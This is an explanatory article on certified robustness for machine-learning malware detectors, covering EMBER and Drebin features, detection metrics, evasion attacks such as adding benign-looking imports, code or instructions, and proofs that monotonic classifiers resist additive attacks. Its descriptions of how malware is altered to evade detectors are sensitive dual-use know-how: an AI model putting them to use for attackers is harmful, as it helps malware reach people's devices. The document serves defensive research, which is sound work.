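# Certified robustness of malware detectors: monotonic models and the features they rely on

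## How does a machine-learning malware detector reach its verdict?

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices run it, for instance by encrypting their files for ransom or stealing their passwords. A malware detector is a program that examines a file and classes it as malicious or benign. Traditional detectors match files against lists of known indicators, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file or the address of a server that criminals control. Machine-learning detectors fit a statistical model to many thousands of files labelled malicious or benign, so they can flag a file that nobody has catalogued. However, an attacker can often alter a malicious program until the detector classes it as benign, using changes that don't affect what the program does when run (semantics-preserving transformations). This attack is well documented, and researchers call it evasion.

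Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated set of changes can make malware evade the detector. One way to obtain this proof is to use a monotonic classifier, a model whose malware score never falls when any of its input numbers rises. An attacker whose changes can only raise those numbers therefore cannot lower the score. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on what the numbers measure and how many malicious files the detector still catches.

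### Reading a file and running it

Static analysis examines a file without running it. It is fast, needs few resources, and can stop a malicious program before it runs. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) explains that a sandbox takes more equipment and time, but malicious code cannot easily hide once it has begun to act.

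Dynamic and static analysis can both miss malicious behavior. A sandbox shows only what a program does during the observed runs, and some malware checks for a virtual machine or monitoring tool and behaves harmlessly if it finds one. Static analysis can miss code hidden in the file, usually by packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores the original in memory at run time, so a static detector sees the scrambled bytes and the routine but little of the program that will run. Legitimate vendors pack software too, so finding a packer doesn't show that a file is malicious. Malware can also evade static detection without packing. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) reports that researchers and malware authors had already evaded pattern-matching scanners with simple code changes.

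### One Windows program, from file to score

Static detection is easiest to follow with a real file. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) presents a dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows programs, released with the code that extracts them, and prints the raw record of one program.

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format, which begins with headers that give the operating system the program's target processor, the point where execution starts and the size of each part. The sections follow the headers and are blocks of content with conventional names, such as .text for code and .data for data. The printed example is small, at 33,334 bytes. Its header identifies it as a 32-bit Intel program and has a build timestamp of April 2013, although the dataset dates its first appearance to January 2017. The .text section holds 3,584 bytes with an entropy of 6.37 bits per byte. Entropy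 measures how unpredictable the bytes are, from 0 for a single repeated value to 8 for bytes that look random, as compressed or encrypted data do. The UPX packer, for comparison, creates one section for the packed data and an empty one that reserves memory for the unpacked program.

A program opens a file or a network connection by making an API call, which is a request to a function that the operating system or a shared library provides. A PE file lists functions it needs in an import table. The example imports 41 functions, including GetTickCount, which returns the time since the machine started. A program can also look up functions while it runs, and those need not appear in the table.

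The extractor also collects strings, which EMBER defines as runs of at least five printable characters. The example file has 170, with an average length of about eight characters, and they include no web addresses or registry keys (entries in the Windows settings database). The extractor also builds a histogram of how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. The value zero occurs 3,818 times in this file, or about 11% of the total. EMBER gives the classifier each value's share of the total rather than its count, so anyone can lower a value's share by adding other bytes.

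A histogram doesn't record the order of the items it counts. Some detectors keep a little of that order by using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive items such as bytes or machine instructions. The byte sequence 4D 5A 90, for example, contains two 2-grams, 4D 5A and 5A 90. The number of distinct n-grams grows very quickly with n, so designers have to discard nearly all of them. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites an early detector that kept 500 byte 4-grams out of more than 255 million.

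A classifier needs a fixed-length list of numbers, but one program imports 41 functions and another 400. EMBER's code solves this with feature hashing, in which a hash function assigns each library-and-function name to one of 1,024 slots and each library name to one of another 256. If two names land in the same slot, the classifier cannot tell them apart. With the headers, sections, strings and histograms added, the example becomes a feature vector of 2,351 numbers, more than half of them import slots. The procedure that turns a program into these numbers is called the feature mapping.

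Anderson and Roth's baseline classifier consists of 100 decision trees. Each tree puts the vector through a chain of tests, such as whether the file exceeds a certain size or whether a particular import slot is empty, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The model adds up the 100 numbers and rescales the sum to a score between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.871, a file scoring 0.9 counts as malicious and one scoring 0.8 as benign. The example file has no published score or label because it is one of 300,000 files that the dataset leaves unlabelled for research on learning without labels.

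Anderson and Roth also trained MalConv, a neural network that takes the raw bytes and learns its own features. It did slightly worse than the trees, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes the EMBER features as a standard definition in academic work. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) updated them in *EMBER2024*, with 2,568 numbers per file. The additions include details of the file's digital signature and 88 entries for errors and warnings from parsing the file.

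### Android and a sum of weights

The corresponding reference point for Android is Drebin, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) presented in *Drebin*. It takes its features from an app's code and from its manifest, the file in which every Android app declares what it needs. All of them are strings, in eight sets:

- From the manifest: the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the intents it listens for (system messages such as the one announcing that the phone has restarted).
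- From the code: calls to functions that Android restricts, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that Arp and colleagues consider suspicious, and network addresses.

Their collection of about 129,000 apps yielded roughly 545,000 different strings. An app's vector has one entry for each, 1 if the string is present and 0 if it is absent. The classifier is a linear model, which gives every string $s$ a weight $w_s$ and adds up the weights of the strings present in the app $x$:

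$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

The detector labels an app malicious if the sum of the weights of its features exceeds a threshold. The weights show which features led to the verdict. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium numbers, the largest average contributions come from the call sendSMS (1.12) and the permission to send text messages (0.84). Weights can also be negative, so a string typical of harmless apps lowers the sum, and an attacker can add such strings.

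*Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) found that Drebin's features were still competitive, though models built on API calls performed better. It also found that training on Drebin's features takes a great deal of computation because there are so many of them.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign files, with these invented results:

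| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Benign files | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, here 940 of 1,000, or 94%. The false positive rate is the share of benign files it flags by mistake, here 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Neither rate means much alone, because lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate and report the detection rate at that rate. The table is invented, but its two rates match those Arp and colleagues measured for Drebin.

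F1 is the harmonic mean of precision ($P$) and recall ($R$), $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious (940 of 1,030, about 91%), and recall is another name for the detection rate. F1 is 0.93 here, but it depends heavily on the proportion of malicious to benign files. With a million benign files instead of 9,000 and the same error rates, the detector would raise 10,000 false alarms alongside its 940 detections, and F1 would drop to about 0.16.

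ROC AUC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. Most of that area lies at false positive rates too high for any practical product. Joyce and colleagues built a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that were initially missed by every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 such products. On these files, mixed with benign ones, their baseline had a ROC AUC of 0.954. The area under its precision-recall curve, which reflects how false alarms accumulate when there are many benign files, was only 0.572. They conclude that the ROC AUC misrepresents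 the model's performance on these files.

A false positive rate of 1% may be low enough for one phone. Arp and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, which works out to less than one false alarm per phone. At the same rate, a product that scans a million benign files a day would raise 10,000 false alarms, each possibly for a working program that someone needs. The commercial scanners that Arp and colleagues tested had false positive rates between 0 and 0.3%, and Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks require less than 0.1%. Anderson and Roth's trees catch about 98% of malicious files at 1% false positives and about 93% at 0.1%, so the stricter limit roughly quadruples the malware that gets through. A detector with a good ROC AUC, or a good detection rate at 1% false positives, may still be unusable at the false positive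 rate a vendor needs.

None of these measures accounts for attackers who try to fool the detector. For that, Herzog and colleagues use the attack success rate, the share of detected malware that an attacker can alter so that the detector classifies it as benign. If attackers rework the 940 detected files in the table and 235 of them are then classified as benign, the attack success rate is 25%. The 60 files that the detector missed don't count, because they were already classified as benign without an attack.

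### Programs and vectors, tests and proofs

The attacker must deliver a program, but the classifier receives only a vector. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of actual objects, here working programs, the problem space, and the set of feature vectors the feature space. The mapping from programs to vectors generally cannot be inverted, because many programs share one vector and many vectors correspond to no program. For example, the EMBER record above lists 170 strings, 1,389 printable characters and an average length of 8.17. If the average is changed to 20 and the other two values stay the same, no file can have that record. Real edits also have side effects: a new import can alter the file size and the byte histogram as well as the import slot. The two spaces hardly differ for images, because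 the pixels are the features. For software, an attack carried out only on vectors gives an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, and Herzog and colleagues treat it that way.

Empirical robustness is the share of detected malware that is still detected after a particular set of attacks has been tried on it, 75% in the example with 940 files. Gimenez and colleagues measured it by running eight attacks, each with a limit of 60 seconds, on 200 correctly detected malicious files. Their text defines robustness as the share that evaded detection, but their tables plainly give the share that was still detected. An ordinary neural network on EMBER features scored 82%, so 36 of the 200 files got past it. A ninth attack or a longer time limit could only have lowered that score. Certified robustness relies on a proof instead of a trial. The proof covers every attack that uses only the transformations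 the attacker is assumed to have (the threat model), including attacks nobody has invented yet. It guarantees nothing about attacks outside the threat model, and it doesn't guarantee that the detector is useful. A program that flags every file as malicious is certifiably robust against all evasion but has a false positive rate of 100%.

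## Why do changes that leave behaviour intact fool a detector?

Much of the research on fooling classifiers concerns images, and it rests on an assumption that fails for software. An attacker may turn a picture $x$ into a picture $x'$ only if the two are nearly the same, which researchers write as a limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance between them:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

The limit makes sense because a person will look at the result. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a scam email with a bank's logo. The sender wants the spam filter to miss the logo but needs the recipient to recognise it, and so can alter it only slightly. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program. A password-stealing program works as well as before with ten megabytes of useless content added, so the attacker can make a change of any size that leaves the program working.

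Distance is also a poor measure because some features are much harder to change than others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that it is easier to remove a digital signature from a malicious file than to add one from Microsoft. The usual distance limit treats all features alike, and increases and decreases alike. In their example with four data points and two features, a classifier trained to withstand equal changes in every direction gets 75% of the points right under that assumed attack. If the attacker can push one feature up much further than down, another point crosses the boundary and accuracy falls to 50%. A malware defence therefore has to start from a list of what attackers can do to a program.

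### Adding, substituting, rewriting and removing

Pierazzi and colleagues divide transformations into addition, removal and modification, which combines the first two. Modification covers both swapping one component for an equivalent and rewriting code more broadly. It helps to treat these as separate kinds because they require different skills and access.

An additive attack tries to evade detection only by adding content to a program, such as sections, imports, strings or code that never runs. It appeals to attackers because it removes nothing the malware relies on. The attacker needs only the finished file. According to Gimenez and colleagues, off-the-shelf tools can add sections automatically, and additive attacks can alter almost any feature that static analysis collects.

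Substitution replaces a component with one that does the same job. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, the attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with a call to the equivalent function CreateFileEx. The count for CreateFile falls by 1, the count for CreateFileEx rises by 1, and all other features stay the same. The attacker has to find the calls and edit them correctly, which takes more work than appending data to a file.

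Rewriting changes the form of the code but keeps its effect, for instance by reordering independent instructions or breaking up a recognisable sequence. It can raise the values of hundreds of features and lower those of hundreds of others at once. Careful rewriting requires the source code or a reliable way to disassemble and reassemble compiled code, because inserting an instruction shifts the address of everything after it. Packing is a cruder form of rewriting that needs only the finished file, and later sections describe it as one way to evade the detectors.

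An attacker can remove a few parts of a file, such as the signature, without breaking the program, but the program uses most of the others. Deleting an entry from the import table breaks every call that goes through it, so removing a static import generally requires the source code. Gimenez and colleagues observe that attackers may not have the source code, since many of them buy or rent malware that somebody else wrote. Those attackers can still add many imports to a file, but they generally can't remove any.

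### Outweighing the evidence

Additive attacks work because added content can lower a detector's score. Take an invented linear classifier of the same type as Drebin's, with a threshold of 0 and a bias of −1 (a constant that goes into every score). The malicious features of some program add 5, so its score is 4 and the detector flags it. The attacker now adds $k$ imports that are common in harmless programs, each with a weight of −0.5:

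$$f = -1 + 5 - 0.5k$$

Eight imports bring the score down to 0, and nine bring it to −0.5, which counts as benign. The malicious features are all still in the file and still add 5 to the score, but the attacker has added enough benign evidence to outweigh them.

The classifier learns negative weights for imports typical of harmless software because, in files that nobody has manipulated, these imports are evidence that the file is harmless, and using this evidence reduces errors. But an attacker can add such an import with almost no effort, and the feature vector has the same entry whether or not the program uses the function.

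Neural networks trained on such features have the same weakness. Herzog and colleagues show that the first layer of an ordinary network assigns each feature a learned list of numbers and adds the lists for the features present. Benign features can therefore cancel malicious ones before the later layers process the result. Decision trees don't add features this way, but a new feature can still send a file to a leaf with a lower value.

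One remedy is to limit the size of the weights, so that no single feature can change the score much. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin's classifier, spreads its weights more evenly for this reason. If no weight in the example could fall below −0.25, and the malicious features still added 5, the attacker would need 17 imports instead of nine. That is a real obstacle if each import takes a lot of effort to add, but it makes little difference to an attacker who can add imports automatically.

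### An insertion can also remove a feature

Adding content to a program doesn't always add to its features. Suppose a detector records which pairs of neighbouring instructions (2-grams, or bigrams) occur in a program, and the program contains the sequence *load, compare, jump*. Its bigrams are *load–compare* and *compare–jump*. The attacker inserts an idle instruction, one that does nothing, after the first:

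| | Sequence | Bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Before | load, compare, jump | load–compare, compare–jump |
| After | load, idle, compare, jump | load–idle, idle–compare, compare–jump |

Inserting an instruction between *load* and *compare* creates two new bigrams and removes *load–compare*. If that pair occurred nowhere else in the program, its feature drops from 1 to 0. If the pair was strong evidence of malware, the attacker has lowered the score without deleting any instructions.

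Inserting one item well inside a sequence breaks $n-1$ of the existing n-grams and creates $n$ new ones, so an insertion breaks more n-grams when they are longer. With 4-grams, it breaks three and creates four. It breaks none only when $n=1$, where the detector counts single instructions. An attacker who can only add to a program can therefore lower some feature values, depending on how the detector maps the program to features. Researchers call a feature fragile if the attacker can move it in the direction that helps evasion.

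### From spam to malware

Spammers found the additive attack first. By 2004 they were padding their messages with words typical of legitimate email, and *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how well this worked. Lowd and Meek trained two common types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the sum with a threshold, as the linear malware classifier does with its features. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

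Adding random dictionary words to spam made filters more likely to block it, because spammers had already been doing this and the filters had learned to treat such words as a sign of spam. Adding the most frequent English words helped spam get through, but a message needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked far better. With the best list, 112 words were enough to get past a naive Bayes filter and 149 to get past a maximum entropy filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 words.

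Maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it wasn't clearly safer, because its weights were more extreme. Its most negative feature alone could move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Still, spammers who had to guess which words to add found naive Bayes somewhat easier to beat. Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests suggested that frequent retraining helps, although a retrained filter still adds up word weights.

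The same method later worked on other file types. Herzog and colleagues report that Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDF documents and cut their scores on the detector PDFrate from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Liang and colleagues got phishing pages past the classifier then used in Google's Chrome browser, again by inserting features associated with benign pages.

In 2017 Grosse and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on Drebin's features. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the attack added individual features to an app's manifest and capped the total number of changes, a practice carried over from attacks on images. Such attacks may need few additions. *Metamorphic Detection of Repackaged Malware* (2021) cites an experiment in which adding fewer than 20 features to the manifest was enough to evade a highly accurate deep-learning detector for Android.

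Rosenberg and colleagues (2018) attacked Windows detectors that process the sequence of API calls recorded while a program runs. Most of these were recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the attack inserted API calls that had no effect, with valid parameters so that they raised no errors. Rosenberg and colleagues had no inside knowledge of the target, and their altered programs also fooled other types of classifier, such as random forests (collections of decision trees). They used a monitoring tool to check that the original calls and their return values hadn't changed. Running a program in a sandbox therefore doesn't stop additive attacks, because the sandbox records the useless calls along with the rest.

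### When is an attack realistic?

After finding a feature vector that evades the detector, an attacker must still build working malware that produces it. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that an attack on real programs must meet, and use them to identify weaknesses in earlier work.

- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to carry out the changes automatically. The designer of an attack has to state what these are, for example that the attacker can add code but not remove it.
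- **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this constraint by a set of tests that both versions must pass. They suspect that an earlier Android attack by Yang and colleagues often changed the program's behaviour, which would explain why so many of the altered apps failed.
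- **Plausibility.** The program must look genuine to a human analyst. An API call whose result nothing else in the code uses looks out of place.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever the defender does to the file before classifying it, such as deleting code that cannot run. The manifest additions of Grosse and colleagues fail here, since a defender can detect and discard permissions that an app never uses. Rosenberg and colleagues' method leaves traces that simple checks can find without machine learning.

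Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" and keep the other three.

These constraints mean that an attacker rarely gets exactly the feature change they want. Let $z$ be the malicious program, $x$ its features, $\mathbf{T}$ the sequence of transformations and $\varphi$ the feature mapping. The altered program then has the features

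$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ is everything else that changes along the way. Pierazzi and colleagues call the entries of $\eta$ side-effect features. An attacker who wants to add one harmless-looking API call may also have to add code that prepares its parameters, and that code has features too. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. Some code fragments that Pierazzi and colleagues took from benign apps raised the malware score on balance, although each contained the benign feature they were looking for.

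Pierazzi and colleagues also prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for an attack to exist. An evasive program can exist only if the constraints allow an evasive feature vector. If they do, the attacker is certain to succeed when they can also produce any allowed vector exactly, which is rarely possible with software. The necessary condition is useful to defenders. If they can prove that no allowed change to the vector takes the score below the threshold, they have ruled out every evasive program without searching through the programs themselves.

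To show that an attack could meet all four constraints, Pierazzi and colleagues built one for Android. It copies pieces of working code from benign apps into malicious ones and makes sure the copied code never runs. It adds at most one new permission per piece of code, and none that Android classes as dangerous. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018.

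Before the attack, the ordinary linear classifier detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90%, while the hardened classifier, Sec-SVM, detected 4,108, or 69%. The attack then evaded both classifiers with every app it produced, usually within minutes, although it had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-copying software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on an emulator (a simulated phone), which is a fairly light test of whether all the malicious behaviour survived.

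### Evasion with twenty guesses

An attacker who knows everything about the detector is a useful worst case, but real attackers usually know much less. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who sees only whether the detector labels a file malicious or benign, and who can query it at most 20 times per file. Their attack, Replicant, also adds code from benign apps. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to learn which pieces of code to add and when to submit the result. The program is trained against a substitute detector, which the attacker has trained on separate data, and is then used against the real target.

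McFadden and colleagues tested seven Android detectors with three sets of features. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, Replicant evaded detection with 96.6% of the malware and needed 3.6 queries on average. They also ran a version that chose its additions, and the moments to submit, at random:

| Target detector | Replicant | Random additions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM (Drebin's classifier) | 99.1% | 74.2% |
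| Sec-SVM | 98.2% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 96.5% | 57.9% |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 99.9% | 82.6% |
| HCC (neural network) | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| DRMD (trained by reinforcement learning) | 90.2% | 16.8% |

Sec-SVM's even weights give some protection against random additions but almost none against chosen ones. DRMD shows how empirical tests in general can overstate robustness. A defender who tried only random additions would conclude that DRMD withstands five attacks in six, but a better attack evades it nine times in ten.

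Replicant's success rate fell to an average of 78.8% over all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, most of which differed in design, features or training period. Random additions still succeeded 59.4% of the time in those pairings. Most of the attacker's success therefore comes from being able to add benign code at all, and the learned strategy contributes about 19 percentage points. The detectors also became easier to evade as they aged, with the average success rate rising from 70.0% for malware from the year of the training data to 95.4% for malware from three years later.

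These rates depend on the collection of code pieces, which contains 3,143 for the Drebin features, and McFadden and colleagues say the rates are not an upper limit. They worked out each piece's effect on the features beforehand and ran the attacks on the resulting vectors. All the apps came from a single dataset of about 225,000 apps from Google Play.

McFadden and colleagues also tried the standard defence, adversarial training, which adds evasive examples to the training data and retrains the detector. After 15 rounds on the Drebin features, a version of Replicant with full access to the detector succeeded only 9.9% of the time, and an older attack not used in the training succeeded 16.3% of the time. The training also lowered average F1 in the first month of use from 0.80 to 0.75.

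They then repeated the training with only half of the code pieces. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% when it could use the whole collection. The training had hardened the detectors only against particular additions, so an attacker could still evade them by using others.

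## Why can no amount of added content defeat a monotonic detector?

Adversarial training hardened McFadden and colleagues' detectors only against the additions used in training. Guaranteeing protection against every possible addition requires a proof, and Gimenez and colleagues presented a general one in 2025 at IFIP SEC, a security conference.

### An order on programs

The theory starts from what the attacker can do. Let $M$ be the set of transformations in the threat model, for example adding a section and adding an import. For two programs $P$ and $P'$, Gimenez and colleagues write

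$$P \preceq_M P'$$

if the attacker can turn $P$ into $P'$ with transformations from $M$, using as many as they like. $P$ then comes before $P'$. If the attacker can only add content, a program with four sections comes before its copy with a fifth section, and the copy does not come before the original.

This relation is a preorder: every program comes before itself, because the attacker can leave it unchanged, and if $P$ comes before $P'$ and $P'$ comes before $P''$, then $P$ comes before $P''$, because the attacker can make one series of changes after the other.

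Unlike numbers, programs often can't be put in order. Adding sections to one ransomware program never turns it into a different one, so neither comes before the other. Two different programs can also each come before the other, as two versions of a program do if the attacker can swap CreateFile for CreateFileEx and back again.

### What counts as robust

A detector consists of a feature mapping $\varphi$, a classifier $f$ and a threshold $\tau$, and it flags a program $P$ as malicious if $f(\varphi(P)) \ge \tau$. Gimenez and colleagues call the detector robust for the threat model $M$ if, for all programs with $P \preceq_M P'$,

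$$f(\varphi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\varphi(P')) \ge \tau$$

Under this definition, no allowed transformation, or series of them, can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one, but a "benign" verdict may become "malicious". *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) explains that this asymmetry suits malware because attackers want malicious files to pass as benign and have less reason to make benign files look malicious.

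A detector can satisfy the definition and still be bad at detecting malware. For example, a detector that flags nothing satisfies it, because there are no "malicious" verdicts for added content to reverse.

Gimenez and colleagues see two ways to build a robust detector. One is to use only features that are hard for the attacker to change, with any classifier. They reject this for malware because attackers can change almost every feature at least partly. The other is to use features that the attacker can change in only one direction, with a classifier whose maliciousness score never falls when features change in that direction.

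### The proof

A feature mapping is monotonic if $P \preceq_M P'$ implies $\varphi(P) \le \varphi(P')$, where $\le$ between two vectors means that no entry on the left exceeds the matching entry on the right. A classifier is monotonic if $x \le x'$ implies $f(x) \le f(x')$. Gimenez and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that a monotonic feature mapping followed by a monotonic classifier makes a robust detector. They call the result straightforward and omit the proof, which is short.

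Suppose the detector flags $P$, and the attacker applies $n$ transformations one after another. Call the successive versions $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_n$, with $P_0 = P$. Each version comes before the next, so the monotonic mapping gives

$$\varphi(P_0) \le \varphi(P_1) \le \dots \le \varphi(P_n)$$

The classifier is monotonic too, and the first score is at least $\tau$, so

$$\tau \le f(\varphi(P_0)) \le f(\varphi(P_1)) \le \dots \le f(\varphi(P_n))$$

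The detector therefore flags the final version as well. The argument works for any $n$ and for changes of any size, in any order.

Because of the chain, the designer also does not have to examine combinations of transformations. It is enough to show that no single transformation can lower the value of any feature in any program, including programs the attacker has already altered.

The proof also applies when the score should fall as a feature rises. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a detector for spam accounts on Twitter. Fake accounts with few followers are cheap and followers cost money, so the score should fall as the number of followers rises. Multiplying the follower count by −1 puts it in the form that the proof uses.

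### Two counts and three changes

Take an invented program with 4 sections and 10 imported functions, and a threshold of 0.5. A monotonic classifier computes 0.1 × sections + 0.02 × imports. An ordinary classifier has learned that harmless programs tend to import more functions, and computes 0.2 × sections − 0.01 × imports. The attacker makes three changes in a row:

| | Sections | Imports | Monotonic score | Ordinary score |
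|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 4 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Add a section | 5 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Add 60 imports | 5 | 70 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Append data to an existing section | 5 | 70 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The added imports let the program evade the ordinary classifier but raise its maliciousness score under the monotonic one. Appending data changes neither count, so both classifiers' scores stay the same. The proof still holds in this case because it requires only that added content never lowers a feature's value.

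Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the linear case. If no weight is negative and no feature is negative, the bias $b$ must be negative, or the classifier would flag everything. The classifier then flags a program $x$ exactly when

$$w^\mathsf{T} x \ge |b|$$

where $w$ is the list of weights. Training pushes the weights of features typical of harmless software towards 0. Those features still help to set the bias during training, but they contribute nothing to the score of a new file. In the earlier linear example, where nine harmless-looking imports were enough for evasion, weights of 0 would keep the score at 4 after nine imports or nine million.

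The proof needs monotonic features as well as a monotonic classifier. Suppose a detector's score is 0.2 times a single feature, the number of imports per section. The classifier is monotonic, but the feature is a ratio, so adding a section can lower it. The program in the table starts with 10/4 = 2.5 imports per section and a score of 0.5. Adding one empty section lowers these to 2 and 0.4, and the program evades the detector.

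Gimenez and colleagues found the same in an experiment with eight attacks. Their monotonic neural network and monotonic decision trees withstood every attack when they used 40 features hand-picked to be hard to lower. With the EMBER features, many of which the attacker can lower, the monotonic network still detected only 71.5% of the attacked files and the monotonic trees 73.5%. The unconstrained versions detected 82.0% and 75.0%. A monotonic classifier has no certificate if the attacker can lower its features, and in this experiment it was also easier to evade than the unconstrained version.

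### Every program and any amount of change

Most research on robust classifiers concerns what Chen and colleagues call local robustness. Researchers show that no change within a given distance alters an input's class, and report the share of test inputs for which they can show this. Later malware often differs from the test files, and the share is then a poor guide to robustness. Global robustness is a property of all possible inputs. Monotonicity is global, since the proof of Proposition 1 doesn't refer to a training set or a test set. The proof therefore also applies to a malware family written next year, provided the detector flags the unaltered program.

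The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. Incer and colleagues, who gave the same guarantee for a detector with yes/no features, assume that the attacker knows the classifier and all its parameters. Replicant needed only a few queries to find additions that worked against ordinary detectors, but no number of queries would find one that works against a monotonic detector with monotonic features.

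*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonicity to the log of a running program, so that each new line can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious. A program therefore cannot hide what it has already done by adding harmless-looking activity. Because the probability never falls as the log grows, a "malicious" verdict reached after two seconds still holds after twenty. This makes such models suitable for use on a customer's machine while the program is running.

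### Where the certificate stops

The guarantee covers only malware that the detector already flags. In the earlier invented example, it covers the 940 detected files but not the 60 missed ones.

The guarantee also covers only the transformations in $M$. A threat model that lists only additions omits the swap of CreateFile for CreateFileEx, which lowers a count. The feature mapping isn't monotonic for an attacker who can make that swap, so the first step of the proof fails. The attacker may still fail to evade the detector, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Robustness against a set of transformations implies robustness against any subset, but not the reverse, so a single overlooked transformation can void the certificate. Gimenez and colleagues accept this and make the guarantee conditional on a risk analysis that keeps up with attackers' abilities.

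Published threat models leave out many attacks. Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing, Herzog and colleagues exclude the removal and disguise of features, and Incer and colleagues assume that the attacker hasn't tampered with the training data. A claim of certified robustness therefore means little without a list of the transformations it covers.

The code that extracts the features must also be monotonic in practice, so that adding content to a file never lowers a feature's value. If a malformed section made the parser fail and record zeros, feature values would drop even though the attacker had only added content.

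Incer and colleagues' guarantee holds against any number of changes that are easy to make and carry no risk of breaking the malware. To evade the detector, an attacker must either take that risk or do more substantial work. They aim to raise the attacker's costs, ideally until the attack is no longer profitable, and don't present the guarantee as a perfect defence.

### Is every robust detector monotonic?

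Proposition 1 shows that monotonicity is enough for robustness, but robustness is a weaker condition. It concerns only pairs of programs where the attacker can turn one into the other. A monotonic classifier that flags a malicious program must also flag every harmless program whose features are all at least as high, even if no attack could turn one into the other.

The ordinary classifier in the table isn't monotonic, because its score falls as imports rise. But if the attacker could add sections and not change the imports, the classifier's score could never fall, so it would still be robust.

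A designer who insists on monotonicity might therefore be ruling out good robust detectors. According to Proposition 2 of Gimenez and colleagues, this isn't so, provided the designer may rework the features first. For every robust detector, they claim, there are functions $g$ and $h$ such that

$$f \circ \varphi = (f \circ h) \circ (g \circ \varphi)$$

and $f \circ h$ is monotonic. The symbol $\circ$ means that the function on its right comes first. The post-processing step $g$ turns the original features into new ones, and $h$ turns the new features back into something that $f$ can read. For the ordinary classifier in the table, $g$ could replace the number of imports by its negative, and $h$ could reverse the sign again. In the new features the score is 0.2 × sections + 0.01 × (negative imports), which is monotonic. The new features are monotonic too, as long as the attacker cannot change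 the imports.

In the general proof, the function $g$ ranks feature vectors by score, giving vectors with equal scores the same value and vectors with higher scores a larger one. For each value, $h$ returns one of the vectors that $g$ maps to it. This vector may differ from the program's original vector, but it has the same score, so the detector's output is unchanged. Since larger values correspond to higher scores, $f \circ h$ is monotonic.

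### A robust detector whose score falls

One step in this proof is wrong. Gimenez and colleagues write that because the detector is robust, $P \preceq_M P'$ implies

$$f(\varphi(P)) \le f(\varphi(P'))$$

Their definition of robustness concerns the detector's decision rather than the score in this inequality. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives every malicious program a score of 0.9 if it has no added sections and 0.6 if it has some. An attacker who can only add sections can lower the score to 0.6 but no further. The detector flags both versions, so it is robust even though the score falls.

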